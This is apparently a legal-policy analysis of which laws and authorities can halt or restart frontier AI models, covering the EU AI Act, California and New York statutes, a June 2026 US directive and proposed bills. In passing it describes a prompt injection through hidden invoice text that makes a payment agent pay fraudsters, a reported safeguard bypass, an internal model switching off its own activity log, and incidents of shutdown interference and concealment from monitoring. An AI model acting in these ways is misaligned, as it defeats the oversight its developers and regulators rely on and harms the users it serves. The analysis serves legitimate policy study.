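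To sue under §17204, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. A non-profit can sometimes meet this test by showing that it spent staff time and money countering the practice, but the companies will probably dispute that the practice caused this spending.

The companies may also argue that California has already decided how to regulate frontier models. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the Legislature has permitted, but it distinguished permitting conduct from merely not banning it. This defence may well fail because SB 53 requires developers to be open about catastrophic risk but does not expressly permit them to build any model they choose.

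The remedy is the bigger obstacle because a judge would have to define which models are too advanced, supervise research at five companies and weigh a disputed future danger against immediate losses. Courts are reluctant to do work that resembles a regulator's. A narrower order seems more realistic, such as one that stops a company from running a particular test until it has secured the test environment. Even that would be a considerable step for a court under a general consumer law.

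### The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign-national employees.

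The department did not order a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*). Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A company with verified records of its customers' citizenship could have complied with the department's letter and kept serving Americans. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

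The legal basis became clearer on 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department had used an "is informed" notice, which newly requires a single company to get a licence to export something. Such notices take effect without public consultation, and the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

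The letter cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. §744.22, concerns exports for military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the department restricted foreign nationals from all countries, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant. The second, 50 U.S.C. §4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

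These rules probably do not cover ordinary use of a chatbot. When a foreign national inside the United States receives controlled technology, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

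The department could argue that a chatbot's answers are a controlled release because customers can extract the model's abilities by training another model on them, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unpersuasive because the rules on foreign nationals inside the country exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

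Rozenshtein suggests a better argument, that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools that the export rules already cover. But the letter targeted the models, not particular answers. The government's case is strongest for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, and much weaker for customers. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

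The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic had disagreed with the directive but complied at once. Defying it would have been dangerous, because a wilful violation of export law can lead to 20 years in prison (50 U.S.C. §4819). Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies (§4821), so companies have fewer grounds to challenge them.

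### The reasons for the order and who made it

The Commerce Department signed the letter but gave no details of its security concern. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, later said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He claimed that the technique could help make a cyberweapon work.

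Anthropic described a much less serious problem. It had received only verbal evidence of the technique, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

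No independent body decided between these accounts before the models went offline. The government's motives were harder to judge because the Defense Department had tried earlier in the year to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth welcomed the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. None of this proves that the concern was false, but a published standard would have made it easier to assess.

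Access returned from 1 July, 19 days after the letter. The AI statutes played no part in the halt. SB 53 gave California no role, and under that law a method of bypassing safeguards is not in itself a critical safety incident. New York's act was not yet in force, and the European Commission's powers over models did not begin until August. European customers lost both models because of a decision made in Washington without any European authority taking part.

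Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that the June directive had none of these qualities.

### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to rule out compulsory approval of AI models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), set up a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models it covers. Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

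Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or permitting requirement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the Anthropic directive a stark contradiction of this. The directive did not formally contradict section 3(c), because section 5(a) preserves departments' existing legal powers and the Commerce Department claimed to be using one of them. In practice the contradiction is clear, because a developer that relied on the word "voluntary" in early June could have lost its newest model two weeks later.

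OpenAI limited its next release without being ordered to. On 26 June, it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. The company said it was limiting the release at the government's request, and chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites.

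The think tank argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to everyone else. The timing supports this, although OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway. Just Security notes that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory licensing system unless an existing statute authorized it or Congress passed a new law. If a developer agrees to a request, the question of legal authority does not arise, and a court has little to review.

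The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain information about it. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the US government could want a developer to limit access to a model while the European Commission can fine the developer for refusing access.

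The law firm Wilson Sonsini also points out that developers have limited means of challenging a decision that their model is covered, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for the decision. Keeping the details of hacking tests secret makes some sense. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government is reviewing them.

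### Bills that would assign the decision

Several bills before Congress would set clearer rules. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press. The narrower *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require both a stopping capability and a power to order a stop. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains both.

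The bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or similar means and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. These companies would need the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off users' access and suspend individual accounts. A company that only published a model's weights would apparently fall outside the bill, so the open-weight problem would remain.

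The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, could order a proportionate response after a "covered incident". These include interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment of a system's actions from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

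A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, about seven times the largest daily penalty the EU could impose on a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

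The bill still would not cover every dangerous model. The Secretary could not act on a laboratory's alarming test result, because an incident must already have occurred. The Secretary probably could not act on a narrow way around a model's safeguards either, like the one Anthropic described in June. The bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not cover the Hugging Face hack. The government could have replied that a test ends when the models escape into someone else's network.

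Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's October article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

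| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | A court, at the government's request |
| Condition | A national security concern, without details | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Court's role | Limited review afterwards | Review afterwards | Approval beforehand |
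| Position in December 2026 | Access restored since July | Not enacted | Not enacted; Anthropic plans changes |

Prior approval by a court would have forced the government to give its reasons in June, and might have spared Anthropic's customers 19 days without the models. Approval need not take long, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The word "imminent" is more troubling, because if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon but nobody was known to be trying, a judge might find the risk catastrophic but not imminent. The government would then have to wait until someone tried, and it might not find out in time.

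The two bills could be combined so that an official could order a halt for a few days on a lower standard of proof, but a court would have to approve any extension. This would work better than Anthropic's draft during a cyberattack and protect a company earlier than the AI Kill Switch Act would. The Center for American Progress supports a similar temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

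### Federal preemption

Congress could also override the state laws. President Trump has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his later policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development. In spring 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considered the California and New York laws possible prime targets.

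An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress has to pass a statute that overrides the state law, or a court has to find that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it (section 5(e)) or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body (section 5(d)). If a defence contract required a developer to keep a model running, the developer might not have to follow a stopping rule in its own framework for that model. California's Office of Emergency Services can also let developers meet a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent, and New York has a similar option.

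Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, although the company has conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If Congress overrode only laws written specifically for frontier AI, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, an attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction under general consumer law. If Congress overrode every state rule as applied to AI development, the Public Citizen suit would probably fail too, and only the developer could decide to halt a model in development unless Congress gave a federal authority or court the power to order a halt.

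## Five cases tested against the statutes

How much the four laws leave to the developer depends on how a model reaches its users. The five cases here involve the same company and differ only in how its model reaches users. The company has revenue above $500 million and has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations for more than $100 million, so all four laws cover it. The answers for SB 1047 describe what the bill would have required. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the same answers as SB 53 except where noted.

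### A chatbot run by the model's maker

The laboratory released its chatbot in October 2026. On Monday 14 December, a university researcher shows that a simple trick makes the chatbot give accurate, detailed help with producing a nerve agent. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the trick to do harm.

The laboratory can switch the chatbot off within minutes, but no law in force expressly requires it to. The chatbot is not high-risk, so the EU duty to withdraw or disable a faulty system would not apply even after 2027. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the laboratory to reduce systemic risks, but a better filter might satisfy that duty. If the laboratory has signed the Code of Practice, it has also promised to restrict or withdraw the model if necessary to make the risk acceptable.

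The Commission can request the model's withdrawal. If it gives the laboratory the usual ten working days to respond, it cannot act before 28 December, though in an urgent case it can act at once. The AI Office could also try to order the chatbot off the market, but that seems harder. The chatbot tells users it is an AI and involves no prohibited practice, whereas failing to contain a chemical weapons risk may well breach Article 55.

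SB 1047 would have required the laboratory to stop offering the model if the risk of mass casualties was unreasonable. It would probably also have required the laboratory to report the failed safeguard to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

SB 53 requires a halt only if the laboratory's own framework does. It does not require a report, since nobody has died and the model has not deceived its developer. An employee might still tell the Attorney General about the problem. SB 53 protects employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no rule. But the Attorney General would then have to go to court under a general consumer law to take the chatbot offline.

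### An open-weight model with thousands of users

Suppose the laboratory published the model's weights and 20,000 people downloaded them. Six months later, a security firm finds that a day of cheap fine-tuning turns the model into an effective tool for attacking hospital networks.

Nobody can stop every copy of this model, because each user controls their own. The laboratory can delete its download page and ask other websites to do the same. SB 1047 would have required the laboratory to stop distributing the model if the risk was unreasonable. Its full shutdown provision did not cover other people's copies, and operators of large computing clusters could have stopped only the copies on their machines.

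In the EU, the legal position of someone who holds a copy of the model depends on what they do with it. A person who runs it at home for private purposes has none of a deployer's obligations (Article 2(10)). A company that uses it to summarise internal documents has no duty to suspend that use, because the use is not high-risk. If a company sells a chatbot built on the model and a national authority finds a breach, the authority can order that one chatbot off the market. Removing the model from European products could therefore take hundreds of separate decisions.

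The Act also excludes free and open-source AI systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibited practices or the transparency rules (Article 2(12)). The exclusion does not mention models, so the laboratory keeps its Article 55 duties.

Someone who fine-tunes the model rarely takes on the laboratory's duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat a modifier as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A day of cheap fine-tuning uses far less than that, and it would not make anyone a frontier developer in California or New York either. Criminal law still applies to anyone who attacks a hospital, but it does not take the model out of circulation.

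A July 2026 change may help stop the use of some commercial copies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added AI models to the supplies for which the maker of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with the supplier (Article 25(4)). Publishers of open-weight general-purpose models are not exempt. From December 2027, a firm that builds a recruitment tool on downloaded weights will therefore need an agreement with a laboratory it may never have contacted. The licence might serve as that agreement, and the laboratory could use it to require customers to stop using a withdrawn version, though Article 25(4) does not oblige the laboratory to do so.

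### A model used only inside the company

The laboratory is still training its newest model and has not released it, but its staff already use the model to write software and run experiments. The monitoring team finds that the model has been switching off parts of its own activity log.

The EU AI Act's research exemption in Article 2(8) probably covers most of this, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or development before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Under Recital 97, the obligations for models should also not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

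Read alone, that last sentence would cover the laboratory's new model, but it is part of a recital, and the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that recitals are not binding and cannot override the articles. The recital is more useful for borderline cases. If the unreleased model also screens messages sent to the public chatbot, it is arguably essential to a service for third parties, and the Commission could argue that the laboratory has in effect placed it on the market.

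Where the laboratory uses the model also matters. Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI *system* into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union. If the laboratory turns the model into a coding assistant and gives it to engineers in Dublin, it may have put a system into service there, and the AI Office would supervise that system. If only engineers in San Francisco use the assistant, and nobody uses its output in the EU, the Act probably does not apply. A company could avoid EU supervision of an internal system by keeping both the system and its output out of the EU.

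The Commission may know about the model before its release. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after it becomes clear that the model will meet it. But the Commission's powers under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern its supply to others. The Commission could try to request a pause in training as a mitigation measure, but only after an evaluation, and the laboratory would argue that the research exemption applies.

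SB 1047 would have been clearer about internal use. It would have barred the laboratory from using the model for ordinary software work if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but would have allowed further training and evaluation. If the laboratory rented its computers, the data centre would also have been able to shut the model down.

SB 53 again depends on the developer's framework. It also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses (§22757.12(d)). An official who reads an alarming summary can do little with it. The Office must limit access to the summaries to staff who need to know, and its express power to pass reports to the Governor and other agencies covers incident reports and employees' reports, but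 not these summaries.

New York gives its officials more discretion. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the March amendments, requires the new office's agreement for any schedule other than every three months. The office may forward the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General (§1422). It still cannot order the laboratory to suspend the model.

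Letting outside testers use the unreleased model doesn't change the result in either state, because both states' definitions of "deploy" exclude access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

### An agent with three companies behind it

A software firm sells small businesses an agent, a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, to pay their invoices. The agent runs on the laboratory's model. A cloud company licenses the model from the laboratory and hosts both the model and the agent. Fraudsters discover that hidden text in an invoice can make the agent pay them. Within a week, 400 businesses lose €3 million.

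Four parties could stop the payments. Each business can stop using the agent, the software firm can disable it for everyone, the cloud company can cut off the firm's account, and the laboratory may be able to end the licence. None of the four laws requires any of them to do so.

Paying invoices is not a high-risk use, so Articles 20 and 26 do not apply. A national authority would also struggle to act, because Article 79 covers risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and lost money is none of these on an ordinary reading. A lawyer could cite the right to property in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the authority would still need to find a breach of the AI Act before it could issue an order under Article 79. Its general power over dangerous products applies only when there is a danger to users' health or safety. If the firm had told its customers that the agent was safe against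 fraud, a consumer or advertising authority might have a better case than the AI authority.

The American laws do not cover the case because the loss is far too small and the software firm did not train the model. SB 1047's duty on cloud hosts would not have applied either, since an invoice agent uses too little computing power.

Even a disaster would not settle who was responsible, because §1427(3) of the RAISE Act allows a large frontier developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. That seems fair to a developer whose customer removed its safeguards. But it also allows the developer to blame the software firm after an accident, although the Act gives that firm no duties.

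The companies may act anyway. The software firm will lose its customers if it does nothing, and the cloud company's contract probably lets it suspend an account involved in fraud, so there is good reason to expect a halt eventually. In the first days, however, the firm may hope to repair the agent without stopping it, and the other two companies may assume that the firm is handling the problem.

### A system that is dangerous to switch off

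In 2029, a water company supplying 400,000 people uses the laboratory's own control system to run its pumps and dose chemicals. One night the system adds too much chlorine at a treatment plant. The company has enough staff to run five of its 30 pumping stations by hand.

This is the clearest of the five cases under EU law because several parties have duties. The control system is high-risk (Annex III, point 2), so the water company, as deployer, must suspend it, and the laboratory, as provider, must correct or disable it. A national authority can also order the laboratory to act. Although the laboratory made both the system and the model, the AI Office has no authority over the system because the EU left critical infrastructure to national authorities.

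Ideally, the water company would stop only part of the system's use, dosing by hand at the faulty plant and letting the system run the pumps elsewhere. Article 26(5) refers to suspending "the use of that system", which does not clearly allow a partial suspension. A court would probably accept one if the remaining use was safe, since cutting off the water supply would endanger far more people.

Preparation matters more than the wording. Article 15(4) mentions backup and fail-safe plans but does not require them in every case. A public hospital must assess in advance how a high-risk system could affect people's rights and describe what it will do if the risks materialise (Article 27(1)(f)). The Act exempts critical infrastructure from that assessment, so the water company does not have to write one. However, the EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive requires essential services to plan for business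 continuity.

A halt higher up the supply chain could surprise the services that depend on the model. Suppose the Commission requests the model's withdrawal because of the unrelated nerve agent problem. The water company's control system would then lose its model, and triage tools in dozens of hospitals might too. Before the AI Office withdraws a *system* from a national market, it must notify that country's authority. Article 93 contains no such duty for a *model*, although withdrawing one can disrupt many more services. The AI Office must inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented, of the measures it takes, but nobody has to ask the water company how long it needs to switch to manual control.

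The Commission could reduce the harm by first asking the laboratory to restrict the model, cutting off the public immediately but leaving hospitals and utilities connected for a fixed period. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this problem by requiring developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not mention it.

### The answers in one table

| Case and who can stop it | Law | Who must stop it | Who may order a stop | How soon |
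|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maker's chatbot:** laboratory | EU AI Act | Laboratory, if it cannot otherwise reduce the systemic risk | Commission (model); AI Office (chatbot), if it finds a breach | After 10 working days; at once if urgent |
| | SB 1047 | Laboratory, if the risk is unreasonable | Court | At once; report within 72 hours |
| | SB 53, RAISE Act | Laboratory, if its framework requires it | Perhaps a court, under general law | No time limit |
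| **Open weights:** each user, for their own copy | EU AI Act | Nobody, for most copies | Commission (laboratory); national authorities (products) | Product by product, usually within 15 working days of an order |
| | SB 1047 | Laboratory, for its own distribution only | Court | At once for distribution; never for most copies |
| | SB 53, RAISE Act | Laboratory, if its framework requires it, for its own distribution | Perhaps a court | No time limit |
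| **Internal model:** laboratory; data centre, if rented | EU AI Act | Probably nobody | Doubtful; AI Office, if the system is in service in the EU | No time limit |
| | SB 1047 | Laboratory, for internal use but not training | Court | At once |
| | SB 53, RAISE Act | Laboratory, if its framework requires it | Perhaps a court | No time limit |
| **Invoice agent:** customers, software firm, host, perhaps laboratory | EU AI Act | Nobody | National authority, but probably not for financial loss | No time limit |
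| | SB 1047 | Nobody, at this scale | Nobody under the bill | None |
| | SB 53, RAISE Act | Nobody | Perhaps a court, under general law | None |
| **Water system:** water company, laboratory | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Water company and laboratory | National authority | Laboratory immediately; usually within 15 working days of an order |
| | SB 1047 | Laboratory, if it risks critical harm | Court | At once, allowing for disruption |
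| | SB 53, RAISE Act | Laboratory, if its framework requires it | Perhaps a court | No time limit |

The clearest gap is in the invoice agent case, where four parties can stop the agent but no statute requires any of them to do so. The internal model case has a different gap, because only the laboratory knows enough to act and the research exemption prevents European officials from intervening. With open weights, requiring someone to stop the model would not be enough, since nobody can reach most of the copies.

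### When several authorities can act

Some products have the opposite problem. Suppose a company that runs a very large social network trains its own model and builds a chatbot into the network. The chatbot reads teenagers' private messages and uses what it learns to encourage extreme dieting. At least five enforcers would have a reason to intervene.

| Enforcer | What it has to show | Quickest step |
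|---|---|---|
| AI Office, over the chatbot | A breach of the AI Act, here probably the exploitation of children's vulnerability | An order after preliminary findings |
| Commission, over the model | That a measure is necessary and appropriate | A request, or an interim measure if a breach seems likely |
| Commission, under the Digital Services Act (DSA) | A failure to assess and reduce risks to minors on the platform | An interim measure if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users |
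| Data-protection authority | Unlawful use of personal data | A ban on processing the data |
| National market surveillance authority | A suspected breach of the AI Act | A request to the AI Office |

Three of these rows describe the same institution, the Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and includes the AI Office. But different departments handle the cases and cannot freely share what they find. According to recital 32 of the July amendment, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so if it refuses, the Commission may have to request the same documents twice.

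Recital 32 also makes the platform's own risk assessment, mitigation and audit under the DSA the "first point of entry" for an AI system inside a very large platform. The AI Office may still investigate breaches of the AI Act. This order makes sense for routine supervision because it spares the company duplicate assessments. In an emergency, it could give the AI Office a reason to wait for the DSA team, which may be waiting for the AI Office's opinion on whether the chatbot breaks a prohibition.

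Orders to stop rarely conflict, because a company can obey the strictest. If the DSA team asks for age checks and the AI Office orders a withdrawal, the company withdraws the chatbot. Orders about evidence are harder to reconcile. The AI Office can order a company to keep all data relevant to an investigation (Article 75a(6)), while a data-protection authority can order it to erase data it should not have collected. The GDPR allows a company to keep data it needs to comply with a legal obligation, so the company could probably hold the teenagers' messages in a sealed archive. It would be safer for the two authorities to agree on this before either issues an order.

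Fines are another reason for the authorities to coordinate. Under Recital 32, they should take earlier penalties for the same conduct into account so that the total stays proportionate, which protects companies from several maximum fines for one mistake. This should not delay a halt, because a halt protects users rather than punishing the company, but the company's lawyers will probably try to treat halts and fines alike.

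### The four months

The national authority's request is the slowest route in the table. The authority has to go through its country's single point of contact and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for suspecting a breach (Article 75(2a)). The AI Office then has up to four months to reply, and only has to say that it intends to act or explain why it does not.

The two chatbots described earlier both press confused elderly people to hand over their savings. The laboratory made one, and a small company built the other on the laboratory's model. Suppose a national authority finishes its work on both on Monday 4 January 2027. Ignoring public holidays, it can hear the small company until 18 January, give it 15 working days to comply and ban its chatbot on 9 February. For the laboratory's chatbot, it sends a request the same day to the AI Office in Brussels, which has until 4 May to answer.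 By then the small company's chatbot will have been off the market for twelve weeks, and many of its users may have moved to the laboratory's equally harmful one.

Other emergency powers may run out during the wait. If a data-protection authority that is not the company's lead regulator halts the chatbot on the same Monday, its urgent measure can last at most three months, so it would expire in early April, a month before the AI Office has to answer. The authority could ask the European Data Protection Board, the EU body of data-protection regulators, for an urgent binding decision, which would normally take two weeks. But the Board would rule on the use of personal data, not on whether the chatbot exploits old people.

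The AI Office has at most four months to answer the request, but it must do so "without undue delay" and take "utmost account" of the request. It can also use its investigative powers before it formally opens a case. With clear evidence that people are losing their savings, it would probably answer within a few weeks. The limit is more worrying when the evidence is mixed, because a small team with many requests will tend to leave the difficult ones until last.

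An authority with evidence of danger but no suspected breach cannot use this procedure. It can share its concerns informally or try general product-safety law, which covers duties outside the AI Act and so falls outside the AI Office's exclusive authority. For a dangerous model, Article 88(2) lets national authorities ask the Commission to use its powers, but the Commission has no deadline to reply.

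### Who may authorise a restart

None of the four laws has a general rule on who decides that a model or system can run again. In most cases the company that stopped it decides alone.

Under SB 53, the laboratory can relaunch an unchanged chatbot without telling anyone, unless its framework requires more. If the repair substantially modifies the model, the laboratory must publish a transparency report no later than the relaunch. Its framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. Under SB 1047, a relaunch would also not have triggered a new statement of compliance, which the developer would have had to send the Attorney General within 30 days of making a model available "for the first time". The ban on unreasonable risk would still have applied, and a court that had ordered a halt could have set conditions for lifting the halt.

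New York's office may be able to improve on this. Under §1429, it can consider extra reporting requirements, including on "post-critical safety incident information". The office could ask a developer to explain what it changed before restarting a model. Requiring official approval for the restart would probably go beyond a power to promote transparency.

In the EU, a provider that disabled its own high-risk system can restart it once the system complies. If the repair is a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment, which providers carry out themselves for most Annex III uses. If an outside assessment is required and the AI Office supervises the system, the Commission is responsible for the assessment but must have an independent certifier carry it out (Article 75(1e)). A deployer such as the water company can resume use once it no longer has reason to suspect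 a risk.

Article 46 comes closest to expressly permitting a restart. It allows a national authority to authorise a high-risk system for a limited period before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life or key infrastructure. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. If the laboratory repaired the dosing fault in two days and the new assessment would take two months, the water company's national authority could let the company switch the system back on in the meantime. Article 46 would not help if the fault remained, even if running the pumps by hand was more dangerous than using the faulty system.

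National bans are harder to end than to begin. An authority must tell the other member states how long its ban will last (Article 79(6)), so it can set an end date. But if nobody objects to the ban, every other authority has to restrict the system too, and the Act has no equivalent rule for lifting those restrictions. If Spain's authority accepts a repair and ends its ban, the company may have to persuade the other 26 authorities one by one. The principle of proportionality would oblige each of them to lift a ban that no longer served a purpose, but each might take months to accept that the repair worked.

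The AI Office can settle the matter in one decision for the systems it supervises, either by accepting binding commitments (Article 75b) or by closing the case when it finds no reason for a decision of non-compliance (Article 75c(9)). But if a laboratory has already withdrawn a model at the Commission's request, Article 93 contains no procedure for getting permission to bring it back. The laboratory could relaunch the model and risk another request, but it would be more sensible to ask first.

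In two of the halts described earlier, an outside authority decided on the restart. Italy's data-protection authority listed the changes OpenAI had to make before ChatGPT could return in 2023, and the US government decided when Anthropic could restore its models in July 2026. OpenAI's Italian users could at least read the conditions. Aviation has a more developed practice. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US regulator allowed it to fly again in November 2020 and specified the repairs, training and maintenance it required. The European regulator did its own review and waited until January 2021. The wait cost airlines a great deal of money, but the regulators, rather than Boeing, decided whether the repairs were good enough.

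A company needs less evidence to justify a halt than a restart. The water company can suspend the control system at night on a suspicion, but it should require proof before letting the system dose drinking water again. Leaving both decisions to the maker does not account for this difference.

### Whether several switches are safer than one

Scholars disagree about what happens when many parties share responsibility, and their arguments bear directly on the invoice agent and the water system.

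The pessimists start from the "problem of many hands", a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson used in 1980 for the difficulty of holding any one official responsible for a government decision when so many contribute to it. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) extends the concern to companies that build products from one another's AI services. It describes an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company cannot see who else is in the chain or what they are doing. In the agent case, the laboratory may not know that its model pays invoices, and the small businesses may not know whose model they use.

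Interviews with 27 AI engineers support part of this. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, asked them about guidelines for responsible AI. Many considered the questions in those guidelines to be outside their power or somebody else's job, often that of the next or previous company in the chain. The sample is small, and an engineer who ignores an ethics checklist might still react quickly to an emergency, but the same attitude would leave the agent running. Hopkins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, add that information about a model can become distorted as it passes between companies, so even a willing party may misjudge the danger.

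The optimists have an older argument about reliability. *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (Landau, 1969) defended overlapping government agencies by arguing that a system with spare parts can be more reliable than any of its parts. Suppose each of three companies has a 60 percent chance of noticing a danger and stopping the agent. If they act independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent, compared with 40 percent for one company alone.

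That calculation assumes the companies act independently. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards can make a nuclear facility less safe. A common fault may defeat all of them at once, each may relax because the others are there, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. In the agent example, if sharing responsibility cuts each company's chance of acting from 60 to 25 percent, the chance that nobody acts rises to 42 percent, slightly worse than the 40 percent with a single switch. Three switches do as well as one when each company's chance of acting is about 26 percent.

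More switches also cause more false halts. If each of three parties has a 5 percent chance of wrongly stopping a system in a given year, the chance of at least one false halt is about 14 percent. A false halt matters far more for a water supply than for an invoice agent, because customers can pay invoices by hand for a day.

In *Ahead of the Curve*, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2025) take a position between the two sides. They accept that AI agents have a many-hands problem under the EU AI Act, and respond by dividing the safety work among model providers, system providers and deployers. Applied to stopping a model, this would give each party a task that matches what it can see and control.

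The pessimists seem right about the invoice agent. No party has a legal duty to act, each sees a different part of the problem, and each can reasonably expect another to act. The optimists have a stronger case for the water system, because the water company and the laboratory each have their own duty, and neither can excuse inaction by pointing to the other. They also have partly separate evidence, since the water company sees the chlorine readings and the laboratory sees the software. But they are not fully independent. If the laboratory tells the water company that the readings come from a broken sensor, and the company believes it, neither will use its switch because both are relying on the same explanation.
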